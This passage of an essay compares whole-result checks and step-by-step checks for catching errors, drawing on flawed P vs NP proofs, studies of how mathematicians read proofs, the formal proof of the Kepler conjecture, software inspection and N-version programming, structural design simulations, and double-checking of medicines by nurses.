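Other researchers soon objected that the solutions of random XOR-SAT problems are arranged in much the same way. If the arrangement alone made a problem hard, XOR-SAT would be hard too, but a computer can solve it quickly as a set of equations. The argument therefore seemed to prove something false. In Aaronson's *The ethics of scientific betting* (2010), a commenter summed up the objection by asking why one couldn't replace SAT with XOR-SAT throughout the proof. Deolalikar promised to address the question in a later draft. Aaronson replied that someone who really had a proof should be able to answer immediately.

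At this point the critics had good reason to think the proof was wrong, but they couldn't say which step had failed. In the calculus example, a reader could check each line against the counterexample and find the first false one. That was much harder here because parts of the paper were vague. One critic complained that the paper never precisely defined the "number of parameters" on which its main comparison depended.

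The errors were in another part of the paper. *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (Lipton, 2010), published on 12 August, includes a letter from Neil Immerman, an expert on describing computation with logical formulas. Deolalikar had used a known theorem that formulas of a certain kind can express exactly the problems in P. These formulas build up their answer in stages, and the proof needed every stage to link only elements that were close together.

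Immerman found two mistakes. Deolalikar had wrongly assumed that no stage depends on the order of the elements. A formula that starts with only the relation between each element and the next can double the distance over which it orders them at each stage, so with a million elements it has the complete order after about 20 stages. Deolalikar had also restricted the formulas to building up sets of single elements, without pairs or longer combinations, and had wrongly claimed that they could still express everything in P. Because of this restriction, the proof applied at best to a weaker class of methods.

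Another specialist added in the comments that this weaker class can't solve XOR-SAT, or even tell whether a set has an odd or even number of items. This explains the suspicious consequence, because XOR-SAT really is hard for the methods the proof covered. Deolalikar's mistake was to assume they included all polynomial-time methods. The XOR-SAT objection was indirect evidence of this mistake, but it took experts in a different field to find it.

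Aaronson's reaction combined a sanity check, the XOR-SAT objection, with an overall impression. Deolalikar could try to answer the objection, but the $200,000 offer only showed how confident Aaronson was. One colleague warned that the offer would draw attention to snap judgements instead of the technical evaluation of proofs, and Aaronson later agreed that it would have been better to state his reasons.

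Aaronson had also correctly guessed that the mistake was in the part about logical formulas, because earlier attempts had gone wrong there. Albert Atserias, an expert on those methods who had objected to that part of the proof, called this unfair to the field, since experts don't find such details difficult. Aaronson accepted the criticism but still thought the pattern was useful evidence alongside other warning signs.

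In *Eight Signs*, Aaronson calls the comparison with 2SAT and XOR-SAT probably the most important sanity check for claimed proofs that P ≠ NP, and believes it has refuted every attempt he has seen. This is one expert's recollection, not a measured catch rate. It is also weak evidence about ordinary proofs, which can rarely be checked against similar problems known to be easy.

### Blum's proof

In August 2017, Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn announced another proof that P differs from NP. Every problem in P can be solved by circuits of moderate size, so showing that some problem in NP requires enormous ones would prove that the two classes differ. In 1985, Razborov had shown that the clique problem requires enormous monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. The clique problem, which is in NP, asks whether a network contains a given number of points that are all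 linked to one another. Blum claimed that a later version of Razborov's method also worked for circuits with NOT gates.

A function that Éva Tardos described in 1988 served as the test. It needs enormous monotone circuits, but an ordinary computer can calculate it in polynomial time. The method that proves the clique problem hard for monotone circuits also works for this function. If Blum's extension of the method were valid, it would also prove that every circuit for Tardos's function must be enormous, which is false.

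On 15 August, Aaronson told readers that the paper probably wouldn't stand. He explained in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP* that experts can react this way to a new claim without knowing what the error is, or even whether there is one. At the end of the month, Blum withdrew the paper, saying that the proof was wrong, though it would take some time to work out exactly what the mistake was.

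### How referees read

Claims to have solved famous problems are nearly always wrong. Referees of ordinary papers deal mostly with competent authors, but they say they also start by considering the argument as a whole.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged short arguments about whole numbers. Seven of them first worked out each argument's structure, such as what it assumed and whether it was a proof by contradiction, and then went through it line by line. This could save time. For example, one mathematician rejected an argument on reaching a line that assumed what the argument was supposed to prove.

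As they read the lines, the mathematicians also made small checks of whole results. Of 225 statements, they accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about six. They accepted the other 77 only after thinking about them. In 19 of these cases they were satisfied after trying examples, and in two a single example was enough.

Asking what else an argument would prove can reveal a gap in it. One of the arguments, for example, was meant to show that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*. It goes from *n* × *n* = 3*x* directly to the conclusion that 3 divides *n*. The same reasoning would apply to 4, but 4 divides 2² and doesn't divide 2. The missing fact is that 3 is prime. All eight mathematicians noticed that a standard theorem about primes would fill the gap. Five called the proof invalid as written, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the student already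 knew.

Weber and Mejia-Ramos, in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), interviewed nine mathematicians and suggested that they switch between "zooming in" on a doubtful step to see whether it follows and "zooming out" to ask whether the general method could produce the result. One mathematician said they first ask whether the theorem is likely to be true and what the author would need to show, then find the main idea and see whether it works. If it does, they said, the details will probably work too.

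Weber and Mejia-Ramos support this idea by citing estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors, although most published theorems are true. Small chances of error add up over a long proof, as they do over the cells of a spreadsheet. If the estimates are right, mathematicians' confidence in the theorems must rest partly on something else, which Weber and Mejia-Ramos conjecture is their judgement of the methods. The estimate of one half is shaky, however. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, traces it to a remark that a journal editor made "somewhat in jest". If the true share is lower, mathematicians' confidence still needs explaining, but the puzzle is less striking.

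Greiffenhagen conducted 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors of mathematics journals, and collected about 100 technical reports by referees. Many interviewees said they check a paper by looking for the key places where the real difficulty must be, rather than reading line by line. One said that an expert who has worked on a problem can open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing that the important step has to be there. They also look for suspicious parts, such as a result that is too strong, a method too weak for the result, or a passage where the writing suddenly becomes less careful.

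This helps referees use their time well. They typically spend eight to ten hours on a paper, and most papers have only one referee. But it also means they skip whatever seems plausible. One referee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent and believed the second. Referees who read this way can easily miss an error that doesn't make anything look strange. The interviewees said that referees rarely find mistakes that destroy a result, and nobody knows how many they overlook.

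The kind of check mathematicians say they trust most also differs from what many referees say they do. In *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, Dreher and Heinze (2018) asked 243 mathematicians when they accept a theorem in their own work. Checking the proof step by step received the most agreement. Partial checks, such as being convinced of the main ideas or trying known examples, received a medium level. A minority rejected everything except a full check. All of this evidence about reading habits relies largely on self-reports, and eye-movement recordings have raised doubts about whether mathematicians begin with an overview.

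### How results come to be trusted

The mathematician William Thurston thought that mathematicians are poor at checking whether a proof is formally correct but good at detecting possible weaknesses in it. In a 1994 essay that Weber quotes, Thurston recalled being puzzled as a graduate student by how much people accepted without a written source. But when he asked about a doubtful idea, they could explain it or name someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge exists mainly in the minds of the people who work on a subject, and that written proofs support it.

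Experts are much better than outsiders at asking what else an argument would prove, partly because they know many nearby cases, including which ones are false and which methods have already failed. Much of this knowledge isn't in any one paper. One of the mathematicians Weber studied relied on intuition and known counterexamples in analysis, but felt obliged to check every step in number theory, a less familiar field.

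Other mathematicians also test a theorem whenever they use it, because a false theorem can eventually lead to a result that somebody knows is wrong. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees remembered a doctoral student presenting a new result. The interviewee saw that it couldn't be true. The student had checked every calculation, and they were apparently fine. The mistake was in a published paper the student had relied on.

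A clear contradiction gives people a reason to keep looking until they find the mistake, but a general suspicion may lead nowhere. One editor couldn't get anyone to give an opinion on a paper. A specialist at a party later explained that experts in the field doubted the result but hadn't found a mistake. Another interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper that neither believed, and they couldn't find an error either. Referees in this position can't show the author what to correct, and the author can't convince them that nothing is wrong.

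## The case for checking every step

Mathematicians say they look over a whole proof before they check its details, but recordings of their eye movements suggest they start with the details. This supports the case for checking proofs step by step.

### Where mathematicians look

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), tracked where 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates looked as they judged whether six short proofs were valid. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after 50% of their reading time and the students after 66%, later than we would expect if they had skimmed the proof first. The figures were almost the same for a proof by contradiction with two separate cases, where an overview ought to be most useful.

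The mathematicians also shifted their gaze between lines more often than the students, 79 times per proof against 53, and most of the extra shifts were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects a line to the one before. The researchers found no sign of "zooming out", which means scanning a proof before reading it line by line. One mathematician said afterwards that she normally does this, but the recording of her eye movements showed that she had not done it in the study.

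As Inglis and Alcock point out, the proofs were much shorter than those in research papers, so the readers may not have needed an overview. Weber and Mejia-Ramos made the same criticism. In their own survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they quite often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it closely.

Longer texts gave the same result. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers from their own fields, between 4 and 53 pages long. They counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper during the first third of the time, and none of the mathematicians skimmed. If 92% of mathematicians really skimmed in this sense, the chance that none of the ten would do so is 0.08¹⁰, or about one in 100 billion.

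But people may use "skimming" to mean something slower. Inglis and Alcock suggest that an entire reading of up to an hour might count as a skim, done before the line-by-line reading. The participants also had to turn the pages in order on a screen, which made it awkward to jump to the main lemma, and they were reading to summarise the paper, not to find errors. The recordings are good evidence against a quick skim but weaker evidence of how referees work.

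### A false proof of a true theorem

Three of the six short proofs contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these proofs in all 36 of their judgements, and the students in 26 of 54, about the rate expected from guessing. Checking the conclusions wouldn't have helped the students, because all three theorems are true.

One of the three, Proof 6, claims to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. In slightly shortened form, it goes like this:

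1. Suppose that there are only finitely many such primes.
2. Then we can list them as *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ.
3. Let *a* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + 4.
4. Dividing *a* by 4 leaves remainder 1.
5. Any number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1.
6. But each prime on the list divides the product *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ and doesn't divide 4.
7. So none of them divides *a*.
8. So *a* leaves remainder 1 but has no prime factor that does.
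9. This is a contradiction.

Line 5 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. This number comes up in the argument when 5 is the only prime on the list, because *a* is then 5 + 4 = 9. With 5 and 13 on the list, *a* is 69, or 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3.

The theorem is true, so no test of its conclusion could expose the error in line 5. Asking what else the argument would prove doesn't help much either, since the theorem also holds with any other whole number in place of 4. A correct proof replaces *a* with (2*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ)² + 1, because every prime factor of an even square plus 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.

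Line 5 is easy to believe because it closely resembles a true statement. Any number that leaves remainder 3 does have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, since the product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1. A reader has to stop and test the line to find the mistake.

All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, but only 10 of the 18 students did. Their eye movements may explain why. Both groups looked back and forth between a line and the one before it more often when the step needed a reason than when it didn't, as with a definition, but the difference was about three times as large for the mathematicians.

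The mathematicians didn't always agree, even after reading carefully. Their judgements of the other three proofs, whose validity is debatable, split 18 to 18. Five of the 12 rejected a proof that earlier researchers had presented as the sound one. One complained that its author had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order. Another proof, about the integral of 1/*x*, relied on "properties of *e*" without naming them, and two mathematicians worried about what it assumed. Inglis and Alcock suggest that mathematicians may have different standards for how much an author can leave out.

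### Leaving nothing out

A formal proof avoids this disagreement because its author leaves nothing out. Every inference goes back to the axioms of mathematics, and a computer program verifies each one. Few mathematicians write such proofs, but many regard them as the ideal. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* traces this view to Saunders Mac Lane and to Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name. They held that an ordinary proof is rigorous if somebody could translate it into a formal one by routine work.

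In Hamami's account, a reader judges whether a proof is rigorous by breaking each inference into smaller ones until each is an instance of a familiar rule. The usual proof that √2 is irrational, for example, goes from "*a*² is even" to "*a* is even". A beginner who can't see why can fill the gap by squaring an odd number, 2*k* + 1, to get 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, which is also odd. If the reader can't fill a gap in a reasonable time, the proof isn't rigorous as written. One invalid inference leaves the theorem unproved, however believable it is.

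Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, came to doubt that people could be relied on to check proofs unaided. In *Univalent Foundations* (2014), he describes two of his own mistakes. One was in a paper from 1992–93 that helped lay the groundwork for a new field, motivic cohomology. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the mistake in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step.

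Voevodsky saw this as a general problem rather than bad luck. He said that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles arguments known to be correct "is hardly ever checked in detail". Line 5 of Proof 6 also resembles correct arguments. Voevodsky also recalled that a colleague had found a mistake in Spencer Bloch's groundbreaking 1986 paper in the field soon after it was published. The new proof replaced a single paragraph with 30 pages of complicated argument.

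The other mistake was in a 1989 paper Voevodsky wrote with Mikhail Kapranov. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson published an argument that the paper's main result couldn't be true. The two had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky went on believing the result until the autumn of 2013.

Simpson had in effect done a correct check of the whole result, but it took 15 years to persuade an author. Voevodsky gives two reasons for the delay. Simpson couldn't say where the paper went wrong, so the mistake might have been in his counterexample instead. And because the authors had strong reputations, nobody challenged them, though other researchers quietly stopped using the result.

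Two mistakes are too few to estimate an error rate, and the false lemma did little lasting damage. Voevodsky proved a weaker version that was enough for every application, which fits the idea that experts can often tell which theorems are true despite errors in the proofs. But the argument for checking steps doesn't depend on lasting damage. Mistakes in much simpler arguments had taken years to come to light, and Voevodsky asked who would find his mistakes in the more complicated mathematics he was moving on to. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be*, he had come to see mathematical work as 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification. He began to use a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs as the user writes them, and said he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes.

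### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. The magazine *Plus* reports that the proof came to 250 pages of text and over three gigabytes of computer code and data. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees to check it, but they gave up after four years. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, was 99% certain that the proof was correct but couldn't certify all of it.

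In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues quote a report that the referees checked particular assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. The referees became strongly convinced that the approach was sound, but the long list of inequalities made it hard for people to check each step reliably.

The conjecture was believable, but that didn't help in judging the proof. Another mathematician, Wu-Yi Hsiang, had claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published explicit counterexamples to his argument. Both proofs end with the same true statement, so the only way to tell which one is sound is to check the steps.

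During the long review, Hales started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. Hales (2022), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, admits that he partly wanted to bypass the referees. To prepare, he rewrote the argument in far more detail, and this exposed a gap in the published version. In one step, the proof slides a group of points into a new position without changing the distances between them. The published version didn't address the possibility that a nearby point might block the way. This never happens, but proving so takes about 13 pages.

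The collaboration finished the formal proof in 2014. It is about half a million lines long, and three separate groups have run all parts of the verification. The referees' 99% certainty was well founded, since the theorem is true and Hales could fill the gap. But they had checked samples and hadn't found that part of the argument was missing.

### Measured catch rates

Nobody knows how many errors readers of mathematics miss. The figures for software are better, because testers and users keep finding errors after the inspectors have finished. Michael Fagan of IBM, who developed a widely copied form of inspection, gives results from several projects in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976).

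A typical team has four people: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer who writes the code, and a tester. Each studies the material alone, then they meet. One of them, usually the programmer, explains the design in their own words, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When the others see an error, they interrupt, and the team notes it and moves on, because Fagan found that people work best with one objective at a time. The team inspects the design before anyone writes code, and the code before anyone tests it.

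The most detailed figures come from a program of 4,439 lines that two programmers wrote for the insurer Aetna in 1975.

| Stage | Errors found per thousand lines | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of design and code | 38 | 82% |
| Programmers' own tests and preparation for the acceptance test | 8 | 18% |
| Acceptance test | 0 | 0% |
| First six months of use | 0 | 0% |

For a piece of systems software at IBM, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. That share is probably a little high, because the total leaves out errors that nobody found. Michael Fagan, who reported the results, was also promoting the method, and he warned that they weren't representative of every situation.

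These figures measure the share of errors found, so a document can still be faulty after inspectors catch most of its errors. Suppose a document contains five errors and inspectors have an 82% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that they find all five is 0.82⁵, or 37%. At Aetna, inspection missed about 36 errors that the team found by running the program and examining its output, which is a whole-result check.

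People who check spreadsheets do worse. They caught 16% of the errors in Panko's wall experiment and about half in the experiments by Galletta and colleagues. Differences in the material and in how people checked could both explain some of this. Panko's students worked alone with little training, while Fagan's inspectors worked in teams and had lists of common errors and the signs of each. Fagan says that telling people to find errors isn't enough and that they have to learn how. So asking someone to read every line may achieve little unless they know what to look for.

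### Cost, fatigue and missing steps

The obvious objection to checking every step is that it takes so much work. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Greiffenhagen cites, thought that checking a proof could be as hard as finding it. By Fagan's figures, inspecting the design of a thousand lines of systems software takes a team of four about 90 to 100 hours of work in total, including corrections. Flyspeck took an estimated 20 years of work.

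Some of the work in Flyspeck arose because Hales was checking material that had not been written to be checked. One task was to verify a program that had been translated three times since he first wrote it in Java. Hales calls it a cardinal rule never to verify code of this kind, and says there were much better ways to proceed. Authors who plan for a step-by-step check from the start can avoid some of this work.

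Inspection can also save more time than it takes. Fagan estimates that an error costs 10 to 100 times as much to correct in the last half of a project as near the start. Aetna's estimating software predicted 62 days of programming for the inspected program, but the work took 46.5 days, including the inspection meetings. One project compared with a forecast is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound wherever somebody will eventually have to correct the errors. That reasoning is less useful to a structural engineer who has 50 hours to review 1,000 hours of work and can't get more time.

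People also get tired. The Kepler referees ran out of energy, and Fagan noticed that inspectors find fewer errors after about two hours. He recommends at most two sessions of two hours a day. At the Aetna team's speeds, its meetings took about 15 hours, or four days at that limit. For long proofs, a computer is better because it checks the last line as carefully as the first. It can verify the main part of Flyspeck in about five hours on a laptop, although the inequalities need another 5,000 hours of processor time. People still have to write the formal proof, and De Toffoli (2024) notes in *Proofs for a Price* that putting a mathematical argument into a form that a computer can check is hard.

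Omissions, which made up most of the errors in the wall bids, are a more serious problem for step-by-step checks, but inspectors can find them if they know what should be there. Most of the logic errors that Fagan's method revealed in the Aetna program were things missing from the design. Inspectors have the specification, and their checklist has a separate heading for missing items, with questions such as whether the program saves each value after calculating it. The gap in the Kepler proof was a missing case, and Hales found it by writing out the steps in full. A formal proof goes further, because the computer won't accept a conclusion until the author has dealt with every case.

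All of these methods compare the work with something written, such as a specification or the statement of a theorem. If a requirement is missing from the specification, inspectors can approve every line of a program that does the wrong thing, just as a computer can verify a formal proof of the wrong statement. To keep their statement of the Kepler conjecture simple, Hales and his collaborators worded it as a limit on the number of balls in a large spherical container, without mentioning volume or density. They also relied on a result about networks that colleagues had proved in a different proof assistant. The team translated the statement of that result by hand and had the main program accept it without proof, and Hales considers this translation the weakest link in the project.

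## The case for using both checks and keeping them independent

People who favor using both checks argue that a whole-result check and a step-by-step check tend to miss different errors, so using both catches more errors than using either alone. The benefit is smaller if an error that gets past one check is also likely to get past the other.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose that each of two checks misses 30% of errors. If the misses are independent, the second check misses 30% of whatever the first one missed, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors get past both. If the two checks miss exactly the same errors, 30% still get through and the second check is a waste of time. Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share *p* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

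*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.09 + 0.21*r*.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both checks miss | Extra errors the second check catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% | 0% |

Two people who check a design separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder for everyone to see. Suppose that half the errors in a design come from a wrong plan, which makes the result look odd, and the other half are small slips that barely change it. A whole-result check might miss 10% of the wrong plans and 50% of the slips, or 30% of all errors. If two colleagues each make this check independently, they both miss 1% of the wrong plans and 25% of the slips. Together they miss 13% of all errors, compared with 9% (30% of 30%) if every error were equally hard to see.

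Now suppose one colleague checks step by step instead. This check might miss 50% of the wrong plans, since every step fits the plan, but only 10% of the slips. It also misses 30% of errors overall, but now only 5% of each kind get past both colleagues, which is fewer than independence would predict. These percentages are invented, but they show why combining two kinds of check can be better than doing the same one twice.

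Using both checks catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of correct results, independently of the other, and one flag is enough to send work back, then nearly 10% of correct results go back. Requiring both flags cuts this to 0.25%, but the catch rate falls from 91% to 49%. One flag should therefore be enough wherever missing an error is much worse than taking a second look.

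### Simulated designers

Researchers can't put up buildings with known design errors to see which checks prevent a collapse, so they have simulated the process. Stewart and Melchers surveyed engineers to measure how well they check, and modelled the design of a steel rafter for a simple frame building. Two separate checks were often enough to nearly eliminate failures caused by human error. *Optimization of Structural Design Checking* (1989) weighs the benefits of checking such a rafter against the costs. The best strategy was for designers to check their own work thoroughly and for someone else to do an overview check without following the calculations. An independent check of the design was worth adding only if a failure would be catastrophic.

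A later paper, *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992), modelled a designer who works through 11 steps to choose the depth of a concrete beam and the steel bars inside it. Each step has a small chance of going wrong, such as 1.3% for reading a value from a table and 6.4% for a five-step calculation. When a result looks unreasonable, the simulated designer repeats the last step, then several steps, and if necessary the whole design. This whole-result check raised the share of error-free designs from 86% to 93%, but it worked much better for some errors than for others.

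| Kind of error | Errors per 1,000 designs before the check | After the check | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Reading a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a ranked list | 12 | 12 | 1% |

A miscalculation can make the answer wrong by a factor of ten or more, but reading the wrong row of a table usually gives a believable number. To find that kind of error, a checker has to look up the value again. So in this model, the whole-result check misses many errors that a quick step-by-step check could catch.

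De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014) simulated the design of a concrete beam in an office building in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*. Without any check, 78% of designs were free of errors. When designers compared their results with the range they thought realistic and reworked any that fell outside it, the share rose to 85%. When a supervisor also made the same kind of comparison, it reached 89%.

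The supervisor found only about a quarter of the faulty designs that remained. But this check almost eliminated designs with very little steel in the top of the beam, and the modelled probability of structural failure fell by a factor of roughly three to five. De Haan's earlier thesis on the model, *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering* (2012), gives a factor of 2.4 to 4.0. Counting error-free designs therefore understates the value of a check that mostly catches dangerous errors.

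All of these results come from models, not from real designers. De Haan and colleagues warn that their error probabilities are quite subjective and that their results are useful only for comparison with one another. Stewart's simulated designer rejects any beam whose depth differs by more than 50% from that of an error-free design, but a real designer doesn't have the error-free design to compare against.

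The more serious problem is that Stewart assumed every event was statistically independent. In the simulation, misreading a table once doesn't make a designer more likely to misread it again, but a real designer who misunderstands the table will probably repeat the mistake. The simulation can show how well repeated checks would work if they missed errors independently, but not whether they do.

### Programs that fail together

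The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. A version of this idea was already in service on the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The method can make software far more reliable if the programs fail independently, and many people assumed they would.

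Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

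Individually, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

A program from Virginia failed on 2,297 of the million inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 97. Both programs failed on 94 of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed together, since the expected number of shared failures is 97 × 0.002297, or about 0.2.

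The students seem to have made the same mistakes without copying from one another, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all turned up at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but did with the program's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line when testing for this. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary tests may remove one person's slips more easily than mistakes that many people make.

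The experiment covered one fairly short program, and supporters of N-version programming criticised it strongly enough that the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment also counted a shared failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. A comparison would have revealed a problem in those cases, so it would have caught some of the 1,255 shared failures.

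Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies and had them write the program in three programming languages (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The 48 programs that passed an entry test had 429 shared failures in a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the company or the language didn't eliminate the shared failures.

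Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same geometry problem. To test one condition, a program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, yet the points fit inside a circle of radius 5. A program with this fault would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, and a second program with the same fault would give the same wrong answer.

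Majority voting among three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence for the method, but much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting worked well against mistakes made by only one member of a group. The groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the 419 shared failures found within each of the three languages.

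Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently when failures have to be extremely rare. For example, if two programs each fail once in a million runs, independence implies that they fail together once in a trillion. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm this. An engineer who relies on that figure needs some other reason to believe that the programs won't share a mistake.

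### Looking inside the program

Voting compares only the outputs, so it is a whole-result check. A programmer can also add self-checks, short pieces of code that test values while the program runs. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha and colleagues compared the two methods on programs for the same missile problem. They asked 24 programmers to write self-checks, first from the specification alone and then while able to read one of the existing programs.

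The self-checks revealed faults that voting among 28 versions had missed across a million inputs. The researchers attributed this to self-checks being able to examine a program's internal state, while voting compares only the final results. This supports using both, because an intermediate value can be wrong without changing the output, and several programs can agree on a wrong output.

But self-checks were not reliably better than voting. Some programmers wrote much more effective checks than others. Some checks that could have caught an error were in the wrong place, and many checks raised false alarms. Combining checks based on the specification with checks based on the code was generally more effective than using specification-based checks alone. Reading the code helped programmers see what to test, but it could also lead them to adopt its author's assumptions.

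### The second nurse

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse gives the answer away, perhaps by asking the second to confirm that a syringe contains five milligrams of morphine, so the second nurse can agree without working out the dose.

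Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on children's wards for *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). According to *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a blog post by the consultancy Human Reliability, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only 1% of doses got an independent one. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses, according to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*.

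This is good evidence against primed checks, but little evidence either way about independent ones. If 1% of doses got an independent check, the researchers would have seen only about fifty, too few to measure an effect on uncommon errors. The wider evidence doesn't settle the question. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found three good studies of double-checking. One linked it to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did it.

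Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that nurses made fewer and less serious errors when they double-checked a medicine that didn't require it. Perhaps a nurse who chooses to ask for a check wants the other nurse to look for errors, not just sign. But the researchers only observed what nurses did, so it could also be that more careful nurses ask for more checks.

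Second checks lose their independence for understandable reasons. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that nurses on children's wards lacked the staff and time for separate checks. Some also thought them unnecessary for familiar patients and medicines. One nurse asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday. As with Nakata's yes-or-no checklists, agreeing is nearly always correct, so nurses get little practice at disagreeing. Zhao and colleagues add that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague.

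### Which judgement should come first

A person who makes both checks alone has a similar problem, because the first judgement can influence the second. A common precaution is to write down the expected result before looking at the actual one. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein seem to recommend the opposite, advising people to assess the parts of a decision separately before making any overall judgement. An interviewer who likes a candidate in the first minute, for instance, may hear every later answer as a good one.

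The two pieces of advice apply to different situations. Writing down an expectation works when the checker can form it independently of the work. For example, an engineer can estimate the weight of an office block from its floor area before opening the computer model. An engineer who sees the model's total first may unintentionally choose a floor load that makes the estimate agree. Writing the estimate down first prevents this and forces the engineer to decide in advance how big a difference would be surprising.

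Delaying judgement makes more sense when there is no outside figure to compare with and the overall verdict has to come from the parts. A manager choosing between job candidates can't calculate in advance how good each one should be. The manager starts with only an impression, and if it affects the score for each part, adding up the scores only repeats that impression.

A design review can often use both checks. One engineer writes down an estimate and puts it aside, and another checks the steps without seeing it. They compare notes only after both have recorded what they found. Hiding the estimate can deprive the second engineer of a useful clue, such as a total that is exactly a tenth of the estimate, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The engineers can still use that clue in a second round, when it can no longer affect the first one.

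The two kinds of judgement are harder to separate within one expert's mind, and Terence Tao's account of mathematical training suggests that separating them isn't always desirable. His essay *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs* describes students who begin with loose intuition, then learn to work rigorously, and finally return to intuition backed by rigorous theory. On this view, rigour should remove bad intuitions and improve good ones, not replace intuition.

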